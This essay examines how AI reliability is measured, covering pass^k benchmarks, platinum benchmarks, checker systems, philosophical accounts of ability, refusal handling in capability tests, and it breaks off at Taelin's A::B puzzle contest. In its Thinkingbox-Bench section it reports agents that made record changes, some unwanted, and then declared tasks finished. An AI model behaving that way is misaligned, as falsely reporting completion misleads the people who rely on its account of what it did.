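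*τ-bench*, which introduced pass^k, tests agents on requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received the necessary information. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 study, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the shop's tasks, but its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task was under 25%. That figure would have been 2% if the model had a 61% chance on every task, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others much less often.

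The researchers also read a sample of failed conversations, and 36 of the failures were the agent's fault. In more than half of these, the agent gave the customer wrong or incomplete information or entered a wrong detail when using a tool. In about a fifth, it completed only part of a multi-part request. One customer wanted to exchange two items, but the shop allowed only one exchange, so both items had to be included in it. The agent exchanged one item first and then could not exchange the other.

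Tasks that required more changes to the database failed more often. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but tasks with many changes may also be harder in other ways.

### A hundred attempts at each question

In *Prompting Science Report 1* (March 2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school tested how much the required success rate matters on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. They put each question to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 100 times and counted how many questions each model got right at least 51 times, at least 90 times and all 100 times. They suggest requiring 100% where no error is tolerable, 90% where human-level error is acceptable, and 51% where the user will ask repeatedly and take the majority answer.

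They also tested a version of the standard prompt without the instruction on how to format the answer. The table shows the share of questions that passed each threshold. The researchers report most results as differences from a guessing rate of 25%, so the shares are accurate only to within a percentage point or two.

| Model and prompt | Right all 100 times | Right at least 90 times | Right at least 51 times |
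|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with format instruction | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, without | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with format instruction | 30% | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without | 17% | 23% | 42% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 30% of the questions under the strictest rule and 47% or 48% under the majority rule. On about 35 of the 198 questions, it was right in most attempts but not all. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which should make a model's answers as repeatable as possible.

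Meincke and colleagues also conclude that at the strictest threshold GPT-4o was not significantly better than random guessing. This is misleading because the baseline they use, 25%, is the chance of guessing right on a single try. Someone who guessed anew each time would have practically no chance of being right 100 times out of 100, and less than one chance in ten million of being right at least 51 times.

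The 25% would be the correct comparison for a guesser who picks one option per question and always repeats it. A model at zero temperature may do something like this, so some of the 30% could be lucky guesses that it repeated. But a score below 25% doesn't mean a model is worse than a guesser. GPT-4o-mini scored 17% without the format instruction because it changed its answers more often, and under the majority rule it was well above 25%.

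Leaving out the format instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by about nine percentage points under the strictest rule but hardly changed it under the majority rule. The instruction therefore matters to someone who needs the right answer every time, but someone who takes a majority vote can probably ignore it.

The researchers also compared a prompt beginning "Please answer" with one beginning "I order you to answer". GPT-4o's results across the whole set didn't differ significantly at any of the three thresholds. But the polite version raised the success rate on one question by 61 percentage points, and the commanding version raised it on another by 63. These are the largest differences among 198 questions, so chance probably exaggerates them a little, but it can't explain gaps that large over 100 attempts with each prompt. A hundred attempts with the same wording therefore don't show how reliable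 a model is when users word the question differently.

Both models are now long out of date, and the researchers themselves noted that stronger ones were already available.

### The most reliable model on 507 business tasks

Newer models still fail often when they have to succeed every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* introduces Thinkingbox-Bench, whose 507 tasks resemble those of *τ-bench* but cover more kinds of business, including insurance and internal computer support. The agent has to follow company policy, ask a simulated user for missing information and update the right records. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, and any unwanted change counts as a failure. Each model attempted every task twenty times.

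The table shows the six models with the highest success rates on single attempts. Its last two columns give the reported estimate of pass^20 and the share of tasks that each model actually solved in all twenty attempts.

| Model | Single attempts | At least once in 20 | Reported pass^20 | Solved 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
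| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single attempts and second on pass^20, but eleventh of 18 models on solving a task at least once. Kimi-K3, whose weights anyone can download, ranks first on solving a task at least once and sixth on pass^20.

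Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra's results varied between attempts on far fewer tasks. Astra solved 231 tasks every time, 129 some of the time and 147 never, while Kimi-K3 solved 68 every time, 408 some of the time and 31 never. A company that can't check the work should prefer Astra, at least for the kinds of task that Astra always solves, but one that could test each result safely and keep a correct one would get more tasks done with Kimi-K3.

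The last two columns differ because the researchers calculated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power and averaging the results. A task that a model solved 19 times out of 20 adds 0.95^20, or 0.36, to the total before averaging, but adds nothing to the count of tasks solved every time. They chose this method because it distinguishes between models even when they solve few tasks every time.

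This shortcut gives results that are too high on average. At a true success rate of 95%, the average estimate from twenty attempts is 52%, while the correct value is 36%. The unbiased estimate for *k* = 20 with twenty attempts is the share of tasks solved every time. The choice of estimate can also change the ranking. Kimi-K3 has a higher reported pass^20 than the older Claude Opus 4.6 (17.6% versus 15.5%), but Opus 4.6 solved 70 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 solved 68.

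The reported figure for Opus 5 seems to be an exception to the stated method. It equals exactly 241 tasks out of 507, but the method would almost certainly add something for the 160 tasks with mixed results. The fairer comparison is therefore 47.5% for Opus 5 to 45.6% for Astra. The difference of ten tasks is too small to show which model is more reliable.

In this benchmark, failures often look like successes. In 81% of nearly 80,000 failed attempts by twelve models, the agent changed at least one record and then declared the job finished. In 43%, the agent left behind a change it shouldn't have made. A manager who read only the agent's closing message would miss many of these failures, and trying again wouldn't undo a refund to the wrong customer.

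The number of steps explains only part of the difficulty. Averaged over 14 models, the success rate on single attempts was 59% for retail tasks, which take about 4 actions each, and 40% for hotel bookings, which take about 9. But it was only 33% for car insurance tasks, which take about 5.

Some failures are not the model's fault. The benchmark counts technical errors as failures, and in an audit of 9,157 conversations, 63 had ended in one. At that rate, if the errors occurred at random, even a perfect model would succeed on all twenty attempts for only 87% of tasks. Two AI judges in the same audit flagged 6% of messages as ones in which the simulated user had made something up, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. Problems of this kind hardly change an average success rate, but a single one in twenty attempts is enough to prevent a perfect record.

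### Easy questions and mastered rules

Once models score 90% or 95% on a benchmark, developers often stop using it and attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether faulty questions explain those errors. They took samples from fifteen older benchmarks and gave each question to several models. They inspected a question by hand whenever any model's answer differed from the official one. They corrected official answers that were wrong and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks.

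Developers had been partly right. In most of the benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half the models' apparent errors. For example, removing 26 faulty questions from a set of 300 grade-school maths problems roughly halved the average number of errors. But none of the 24 models got all 274 remaining questions right. OpenAI's o1, one of the best at the time, missed two.

A model that is right 99% of the time would answer all 274 questions correctly in only about 6% of attempts. On the practical argument, two mistakes in 274 might be too many for a payroll system but acceptable for a homework helper.

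The kind of mistake matters more for the argument about mastering a rule. Vendrow and colleagues found that an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up in division word problems when the answer was already a whole number. In one problem, 4,422 students needed buses with six seats each. The model correctly calculated 737 buses, then wrote that there can't be a fraction of a bus and answered 738. On newly generated problems of this kind, it made the same error 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number, and much less often when the answer had many divisors.

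Someone who knows when to round up doesn't do it more often because the answer is prime. The pattern suggests that the model was not following the rule "round up if there is a remainder", even though it followed the rule for division. Three other models had a similar problem. When asked which of two events happened second, they named the first event more than 85% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in one example after correctly working out the order.

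These examples support the mastery argument better than scattered failures do. Rare mistakes unrelated to anything about the questions would look like the slips of a person who knows the rule but sometimes loses concentration. To tell scattered failures from patterned ones, a tester has to vary the questions systematically, as Vendrow and colleagues did, and see where the mistakes cluster.

Success also doesn't show that a model has followed a rule. *τ-bench* reran its tasks after removing the company's written policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate on the shop's tasks fell only from 61% to 57%, so it probably solved most of them by common sense. On the airline's tasks, where the rules are more complicated and arbitrary, the rate fell from 33% to 11%. Even a perfect score on the shop's tasks would therefore be weak evidence that a model applies the policy, because the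 model could still break the rules whenever they require something that common sense doesn't suggest.

### The size of an error

A count of failures gives a misspelled name the same weight as a deleted database. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should measure the size of errors as well as their frequency. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 competition for statisticians. The task was to write one program to estimate a treatment's effect in each of 7,700 simulated datasets. The organisers knew the true effects, but competitors had to write their programs without seeing the data.

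The model wrote twenty programs. Three didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the field in the original competition, where the main entrants were statisticians with PhDs, and none matched the best entries. Five had very large typical errors, of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome (a measure of how much the outcome varies from case to case). On this scale, 0.8 already counts as a large treatment effect.

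They trace these errors to subtle mistakes in the method, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the least certain estimates. Someone who ran the model once would have had a 40% chance of getting a respectable program and a 10% chance of getting one that was wrong by billions. The average error over the seventeen programs that ran would also be a poor guide to any one of them, because two programs account for nearly all of it.

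However, a larger error isn't always more harmful. A program that doesn't run wastes a few minutes, and a statistician would throw out an estimate of 200 billion standard deviations at once. An error of 3 is far more likely to end up in a published result. The program with this error also had an average bias of −2.8, so it must have been wrong in the same direction on most of the datasets. Comparing the datasets with one another might therefore not have revealed the problem.

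Measuring a different quality of the programs doesn't necessarily help either. For example, a program's 95% uncertainty range should contain the true effect 95% of the time. The program with the worst estimates came close to this, but only because its ranges were on average 75 billion standard deviations wide.

The study covers one task and one model, which newer ones have since replaced. Perrett and colleagues compare twenty runs of that model with entries from different statisticians, so the human results mix differences in skill with chance and don't show how much each statistician would vary if they started again. Still, the study weakens any rule based only on the number of successes. A company might accept a model that makes small mistakes in one case in ten, but reject one that makes a ruinous mistake in one in a thousand.

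### Objections from people and from testing

The most obvious objection is that people who can do a task don't succeed every time either. Someone who is right 98% of the time has only a 67% chance of getting twenty cases in a row right.

A defender of the practical argument can reply that a model may do the work of thousands of people. An agent that mishandles one request in a hundred makes 10,000 mistakes in a million conversations, and if a particular wording causes a mistake, the agent will repeat it for every customer who uses that wording. *τ-bench* calls for consistency with work on this scale in mind. But a company with thousands of human employees also makes thousands of mistakes, and it manages them with supervisors, refunds and apologies. So the reply is convincing only where the company can't manage the model's mistakes in the same way, or where those mistakes do more harm than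 human ones.

The objection is harder to answer when the argument is about mastering a rule. If people who occasionally slip have still mastered addition, occasional failure can't show that a model hasn't. A defender of the view has to point to failures that a person who knew the rule would not make, such as rounding up more often when the answer is prime.

Another objection is that no finite test can establish that a model succeeds every time. A model that succeeds in twenty out of twenty attempts could still have a true success rate of 83%.

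Most defenders of this view don't ask for proof that the model never fails. Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable if it "always (or nearly always)" answers clear questions correctly. Using pass^k also means choosing a number of attempts, *k*, which amounts to choosing a minimum success rate, just as it does for pass@k. The average required rate is *k*/(*k* + 1), compared with 1/(*k* + 1) for pass@k, so using pass^8 is roughly like requiring a success rate of 89%, and pass^20 roughly 95%.

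This makes the view easier to defend but less distinctive. Someone who requires 95% has to explain why 90% is too low and 99% is unnecessary, and the explanation will depend on how serious a mistake would be.

### Building a dependable system from an undependable model

Engineers often build dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail, so a model may not need to be reliable on its own. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing the whole job. If a program checks every step perfectly and the agent may repeat a failed step once, the success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and the chance of finishing the job rises to 95%.

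This depends heavily on the checker. If it misses one wrong step in five, a single retry raises the chance of finishing only to 79%, and unlimited retries raise it to 81%. The calculation also assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that a failed step does no lasting damage. The second assumption fails for steps that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

*El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for chemistry. The system limits which calculation an agent may run next and checks the agent's input before running it. If the input is invalid, the agent gets an error message and can correct it. The researchers tested the system on six university-level quantum chemistry exercises, at two levels of difficulty and with ten repeats of each.

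With GPT-5, the system scored about 99% on average, both on its numerical results and on an AI judge's assessment. The researchers counted a run as successful only if its numerical results were perfect and the judge gave it more than 90%. By that standard, the chance of at least one success in three runs was 99%, but the chance of three successes was only 54%. A success rate of about 81% on every exercise would produce both figures. An average score of 99% can therefore be consistent with failing about one run in five, because a slightly wrong run still earns most of the marks.

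The checks also catch only certain kinds of mistakes. In one exercise, GPT-4.1 often built cycloalkenes when the task called for cycloalkanes, which are ring-shaped molecules without a double bond. A cycloalkene is a valid molecule, so a check for valid input would accept it. To catch the mistake, the system would have to compare the molecule with the user's request.

Someone who believes that a model must succeed every time can accept all of this and apply the standard to the whole system. An airline doesn't need a model that never makes a mistake if another program reliably blocks every wrong booking. But the airline then has to test the two together, on enough bookings to measure how often a mistake still gets through.

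## What it means to say that something can do a task

Suppose a model solves a puzzle in three of five attempts, and two people disagree about whether it can solve the puzzle. They might have different expectations of the model, such as how it would do on a similar puzzle, or they might have the same expectations and only use the word "can" differently. Philosophers have long argued about this word, mostly with examples about golfers, dart players and pianists, and their accounts help to show how much of the disagreement about models is only about the word.

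### A missed putt and a lucky dart

In *Ifs and Cans* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin imagined missing a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions, not just in better ones. If Austin is right, one failure doesn't show that someone lacks an ability, so a person who says a model "can" do a task only if it succeeds every time is using the word more strictly than he did. Some philosophers reply that Austin was able to hole short putts in general, but not this one.

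One success doesn't seem to establish an ability either. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023) describes Susie, a small child who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Even if her next throw hits, many people would hesitate to say that she was able to hit the bullseye, because the hit was pure luck.

Anthony Kenny made a similar point in 1976 with a pack of cards. In Mandelkern's version, Alice is about to draw a card at random. According to Kenny, she can't draw a red card and she can't draw a black one, because she has no control over the colour. But she will certainly draw one or the other. If success showed ability, then she could draw a card of whichever colour she drew, which Kenny denies.

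Philosophers who side with Kenny say that a person can do something only if it is under their control. On a strict version of this account, something about the person has to guarantee the outcome. On a looser version, the person needs a good chance of succeeding if they try.

A model that solves a puzzle in three of five attempts can solve it under the looser version if 60% is a good chance. It probably can't under the strict version, because its random picks decide whether it succeeds, much as the shuffle decides which card Alice draws. The comparison somewhat understates the model's influence, though. The shuffle gives every card the same chance, whereas training makes some of the model's answers far more likely than others. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on a hard puzzle has a large influence on the outcome, even though it can't guarantee success.

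### Does one success show an ability?

Whether something can do a task depends on whether we mean a general or a specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains the difference using the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a ball and a racket, she has the specific ability to serve, which means she is in a position to do it on this occasion. When she is miles from any court and has no racket, she has only the general ability. Similarly, a model may have the general ability to look up flight times but lack the specific ability today because its user hasn't connected it to the internet.

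Mandelkern argues that one success, even a lucky one, shows a specific ability. His evidence is how people judge probabilities. Suppose Susie will throw a dart at three o'clock. A natural estimate of the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye is 0.1%. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because she certainly has no control over where the dart lands.

Mandelkern argues that people who say 0.1% aren't just giving the chance that she *will* hit the bullseye. If there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all, the chance that she hits the bullseye is 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit it still seems to be 0.1%. In all his examples, the chance that someone is able to do something is at least as high as the chance that they try and succeed. We should expect this if trying and succeeding implies being able, because a claim can't be more probable than something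 it implies.

In Kenny's card example, then, the chance that Alice can draw a red card seems to be one half. We shouldn't say beforehand that she can, but only because we don't know whether it is true.

The evidence for this is thin, consisting of Mandelkern's own judgments, an informal poll and a few judgments about sentences in Hindi and French. But the examples are simple enough for readers to check against their own sense of the word.

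Mandelkern thinks that the judgments support the conditional analysis, an old idea that someone is able to do a thing if they would succeed if they tried. The chance that they are able to do it is then normally their chance of succeeding if they try. The analysis also works for things that don't try to do anything, such as a lift, because the people who load the lift do the trying. If a lift loaded with 3,000 pounds has a 30% chance of snapping its cable, the chance that it is able to carry 3,000 pounds is 70%. The analysis suits a language model too, because a user can try to solve a puzzle with it whether or not the model itself tries to do anything.

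On this account, the model was able to solve the puzzle on the three attempts when it succeeded. On the simplest version of the account, it was not able to solve it on the two attempts when it failed, which contradicts Austin. If the model's true success rate is 60%, there is a 60% chance that it will be able to solve the puzzle on the sixth attempt.

The simplest version also has trouble with things that people do only when they aren't trying. A man who tries to breathe normally for five minutes will probably fail, but he can breathe normally by playing the piano. Mandelkern therefore prefers a version on which someone can do a thing if trying some available action would bring it about. What counts as an available action depends on the conversation. Suppose Louise may buy one of a thousand lottery tickets, one of which will win. If the action is "buy a ticket", the chance that she can win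 is one in a thousand. If the actions are "buy ticket 1", "buy ticket 2" and so on, she certainly can win, because one of those actions is buying the winning ticket.

In that second sense, any program that can print every possible text can also prove every provable theorem. Someone who says that one success is enough to show that a model can do a task should not mean "can" in this sense, because then no success would be needed.

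Mandelkern's argument supports that view less than it may seem to, because he takes it as obvious that doing something once doesn't show a general ability. A mathematician who wants a proof of one theorem only needs the model to be able to prove it on one occasion. But AISI's claim that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks is general. Three successes in ten attempts at a single simulated network support it only to the extent that other networks resemble that one.

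### How much success is enough

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, builds success rates into the meaning of "ability". On her account, an agent has the ability to do something if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. If *I* stands for the size of the set of those situations, and *P* for the size of the part in which she succeeds, then

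modal success rate = *P* / *I*.

"Modal" means that the rate covers situations that could arise, including many that never will. Jaster contrasts the modal success rate with the agent's track record, which is the proportion of actual attempts that succeeded. The track record is evidence for the modal rate, much as an observed success rate is evidence for the true one.

Jaster says that what counts as "sufficiently high" depends on the context, just as what counts as "tall" does. A tall two-year-old is shorter than a short basketball player. Similarly, someone who has driven only once or twice can truthfully say that she can drive when a friend wants a car moved across an empty car park, and that she can't when the friend wants it moved across a crowded city.

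By this account, a model that solves a puzzle in three of five attempts can solve it only in contexts where a 60% success rate is enough. A mathematician who says that it can and an airline manager who says that it can't may therefore both be right. But if they are deciding together whether to use the model, they need to agree on a threshold, which they can't derive from the meaning of "can".

People also differ in how well they do a thing when they succeed. Jaster calls this achievement, as opposed to reliability, and sketches how the two might combine:

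overall rate = (*m* × *R*) + (*n* × *A*).

Here *R* is the proportion of successes and *A* is the average quality of the performances, with each failure counting as zero. The weights *m* and *n* depend on what matters in the context. Suppose the model's three correct solutions get marks of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for clarity. Then *R* is 0.6 and *A* is 2.4/5, or 0.48. Someone who weights *R* and *A* equally would give the model 0.54, while someone who only wants the right answer would give it 0.6. Jaster offers the formula as a toy model and doesn't suggest that people calculate this way.

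The average isn't always the right measure of achievement. We may judge a pianist by her best performance and an emergency doctor by his worst, though we usually judge a fund manager by his average. Standards for language models vary in the same way. Pass@k resembles the pianist's standard because it requires only one success in k attempts, while pass^k resembles the doctor's because it requires all k attempts to succeed.

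The context also determines which situations are relevant. Fred has often done handstands, but today his arm is broken. He still has the general ability to do a handstand, because he succeeds in most of the relevant situations when we ignore the broken arm. But he lacks the specific ability to do one today, because he fails in nearly all the situations in which his arm is broken. If we hold every fact about the occasion fixed, only the actual situation is left, and the success rate can only be 0% or 100%.

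A model's success rate depends on what we hold fixed. If we fix the prompt, the settings and all the random choices, the model always gives the same answer, so it always succeeds or always fails. If we let only the random choices vary, the rate may be 60%. If we also vary the wording or use other problems of the same kind, the rate may be different. People who quote different rates for the same model may be holding different things fixed.

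Other philosophers speak of fallibility, the opposite of what Jaster calls reliability. Austin and a professional golfer can both hole a short putt, but the professional's ability is less fallible because the professional is less likely to miss. On this approach, the model in our example can solve the puzzle, with a fallibility of about 40%. Stating the fallibility is more informative than a plain "yes", and it lets us compare two models without agreeing on a threshold success rate.

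The obvious measure of fallibility, the share of attempts that fail, can leave out the times when someone fails to try. A golfer might hole every putt he attempts but often get distracted before attempting one. None of his attempts fail, yet we can't count on him to hole a putt. One remedy is to count every occasion when he didn't hole the putt, except those when he left it on purpose. Language models raise the same problem when they refuse a task or stop before they have properly started.

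### When a model counts as trying

Someone can be able to do something and still be very unlikely to do it. A lecturer is able to take off her shoes and leave the room in the middle of a talk, but she almost certainly won't. Similarly, a model trained to refuse requests for computer viruses may refuse 99 requests in 100 and write a working virus for the other one. Its 1% success rate would then badly understate what it can do.

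Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* adapts the conditional analysis to such cases. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which the model reliably succeeds across items when its output is best explained as directed at the task. The background conditions include the prompt and how a program turns the model's probabilities into text. The account uses "directed at the task" in place of "trying" so that it doesn't depend on whether models have intentions.

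Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary model called UNIFORM to show why the success has to be reliable. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random, with an equal chance for each token in its vocabulary. It could give any answer that a real language model gives, but they conclude that very few claims about what UNIFORM can do are true.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10^100 attempts. But if the right answer is a single token, UNIFORM would have an even chance of producing it at least once in about 69,000 attempts. If one success in enough attempts showed that a model can do a task, UNIFORM would also qualify. Pass@k has this problem with guessing when *k* is large.

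UNIFORM "can" still give a right answer in one sense, since it sometimes does. Harding and Sharadin accept this but think a different sense matters when evaluating a model. Mandelkern's argument is about success on one occasion, so it doesn't contradict their analysis of general abilities.

Reliable success isn't enough either, because it may be a coincidence. Suppose a man separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries by how worn they are. If the forgeries happen to be the worn ones, he will get every vase right without being able to detect forgeries. Or suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers.

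Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for such cases. The tester changes the input in two ways:

- A change that matters to the task should change the output. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding should give a different answer.
- A change that doesn't matter to the task should leave the output as it was. If "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?", the answer should stay the same.

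The model that always answers 57 fails the test because it gives the same answer when 23 becomes 24. A model that follows an instruction to name a random number between 50 and 60 will sometimes output 57, but it fails because its answer also changes when only the wording changes. The test doesn't require the original answer to be right, so a model that tries to add but gets the sum wrong can still pass.

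The test has limits, some of which Harding and Sharadin point out. In some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters. It is hard to say how much rewording is enough to rule out that the model memorised the answer. And two internal processes that always produce the same output will both pass or both fail, so telling them apart may require looking inside the model.

A model's answers also vary at random, so a model that solves a puzzle 60% of the time will be right with one wording and wrong with the other in 48% of paired attempts, even if the wording doesn't affect its success rate. To apply the test fairly, a tester has to run each wording many times and compare how often each answer occurs. Otherwise the tester may mistake real failures for cases where the model didn't try, and leaving those failures out would raise the model's score.

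### Refusals and real failures

Harding and Sharadin recommend an evaluation procedure that follows from their definition. The tester decides what counts as success, collects many items and runs the model on them under several sets of background conditions. The tester then uses a test chosen in advance to discard every output that isn't directed at the task. The model has the capability if and only if it succeeds reliably on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions.

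Suppose a model is given a task ten times under the same conditions. It succeeds five times, refuses twice, and tries but fails three times. Its success rate is 50% (5 out of 10) if refusals count as failures and 62.5% (5 out of 8) if they are excluded. If the required rate is 60%, the model passes only when refusals are excluded. The table compares this case with three others and gives exact 95% intervals for the rate without refusals.

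| Results of ten attempts | Rate with refusals | Rate without refusals | 95% interval without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 50% | 50% | 19–81% |
| 5 successes, 2 refusals, 3 failures | 50% | 62.5% | 24–91% |
| 1 success, 9 refusals | 10% | 100% | 2.5–100% |
| 10 refusals | 0% | undefined | none |

The third row shows that a high success rate among attempts can mean little when the model attempts few of the items. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of items. They also suggest reporting how often it tries. Multiplying that figure by the success rate among attempts gives the overall rate. In the second row, the model tries 80% of the time and succeeds in 62.5% of those attempts, so its overall rate is 50%.

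Which figure to use depends on what it is for. An airline should use the 50%, because a customer is no better off when the model refuses to change a booking than when it gets the change wrong. Someone who worries that a criminal will find a way round the refusals should use the 62.5%. Harding and Sharadin think that the usual training against harmful answers mostly changes how often a model tries, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try. If a separate program blocked every harmful answer, the whole system would lack the ability, but the model inside it would still have it.

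The last row is harder. Harding and Sharadin consider a model that never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability, although it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They note that they could adopt the version Mandelkern prefers, with available actions, but they don't commit to it. Jaster's account covers the case directly. A person in a coma can't raise her arm, even if she would raise it if she intended to, because she can't form the intention. She is in a coma in all the relevant situations, so she never intends to raise her arm in them, and there is no success rate to calculate. But ten refusals don't show that a model is in this position, since an eleventh prompt might get it to try.

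Testers can't always tell whether a model has refused a task or is unable to do it. When a model stops partway through the Tower of Hanoi and writes that the full list of moves would be too long, it may be declining a tedious task or unable to finish. A tester who discards all such answers will overestimate the ability of a model that stops whenever a puzzle is too hard for it.

A comparison between models and people should score both by the same rules. The study behind ARC-AGI-2 counted it as a failure when a person looked at a puzzle for six seconds and moved on. A tester who leaves out a model's refusals should probably leave out these brief looks too, which would raise the human score.

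### What is left once people state a threshold

Harding and Sharadin don't say how often a model has to succeed to be reliable. They note that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be a concern. Their account rules out UNIFORM and coincidences, but it doesn't settle whether the threshold is one half, the human rate or nearly every time. For those harmful capabilities, it is even compatible with the view that one success is enough.

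Much of the dispute about the puzzle disappears if the four people say what they mean instead of using the word "can", because they can all accept the same conclusions. Someone who accepts one success means that the true success rate is above zero, which the three successes show, provided they weren't flukes. Someone who requires success every time means that the model never fails, which the two failures disprove. Five attempts are too few to settle whether the true rate is at least one half. Nobody has measured how often people succeed at the task, so we don't know whether the model's rate is as high as theirs.

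People may still disagree about what success rate to use as the threshold for a decision. Suppose a law applied to any model that "can" break into a company's network. Setting the threshold at 10% instead of 50% would change which developers had to obey the law. That choice would depend on how much harm a break-in does and how much the precautions cost, not on the dictionary definition of "can".

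Two people who accept the same count and the same threshold may also explain the successes differently, and so disagree about how the model will do on new items. One may think that the model has mastered a rule, and the other that it relies on a shortcut, like the man who sorts vases by wear. A tester can investigate this disagreement about the model by choosing items on which the rule and the shortcut give different answers.

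People may also disagree about whether a model can do a task because they choose different conditions. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that fails with ninety-nine prompts and succeeds reliably with the hundredth has the capability, as long as the hundredth prompt doesn't give the answer away. Someone who has used only the first ninety-nine may well say the model can't do the task, even if they and someone using that definition both require a 90% success rate.

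## Whether success under a tuned prompt belongs to the model

A prompt can help a model without giving the answer, by explaining a method, showing worked examples or warning about a common mistake. When a model fails with a plain prompt and succeeds with a tuned one, some people say the tuned prompt revealed an ability the model already had. Others say the prompt's author supplied part of the solution, so the success isn't the model's alone.

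Either description can be right, depending on how much of the answer the prompt contains. When the task is a sum, most tuned prompts fall somewhere between "take your time", which contains no information about the answer, and "the answer is 57", which contains all of it.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish what someone knows (competence) from what they do when tested (performance). Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses may know the grammar but lack the memory to follow it.

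Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence when they compare people with machines, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But infants watching puppet shows stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests surprise. They seem to know that things fall, and may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands.

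Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, but this might only be because its vocal tract is unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the only problem.

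Firestone describes a similar test with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. One classifier, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People choosing from the same kind of list agreed with such classifiers more often than chance would predict, so the mistake may be less bizarre than it looks. By contrast, nine classifiers trained to say whether two shapes were the same or different did little better than guessing. That task had only two labels and people found it easy, so Firestone found no obstacle that would excuse the failure.

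Andrew Lampinen's study of nested grammar examines a comparison in which people had received training and the language models had not. If the models do worse in such a comparison, they may not know the grammar, or they may only lack practice.

The puppet show is good evidence because it couldn't have taught the infants about gravity. A tuned prompt is harder to interpret because it may both remove an obstacle and teach the model something.

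### A $10,000 prize for a prompt

In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin claimed that GPTs would never solve a simple puzzle he had devised. He meant any model built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, gives the rules. The puzzle is a row of symbols of four kinds: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the solver rewrites them:

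- `A# #A` and `B# #B` disappear.
- `A# #B` becomes `#B A#`.
- `B# #A` becomes `#A B#`.

The solver continues until no signs face each other. Taelin's own example has five symbols and takes three steps:

| Row | Next step |
|---|---|
| `B# A# #B #A B#` | `A# #B` change places |
| `B# #B A# #A B#` | `B# #B` disappear |
| `A# #A B#` | `A# #A` disappear |
| `B#` | finished |

The order of the steps doesn't affect the result, because two pairs that need rewriting can never share a symbol. So solving the puzzle takes patience and accuracy but no ingenuity.

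In *A::B Prompting Challenge*, Taelin offered $10,000 for a prompt with which a model could solve at least 45 of 50 random puzzles (90%), each a row of twelve symbols. Entrants could choose any public transformer model and write a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, which could include code and worked examples. The model had to give its solution in a single reply of up to 32,000 tokens, without running code, searching the internet or receiving extra training.

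The example in the contest rules is

`A# B# #B A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#`

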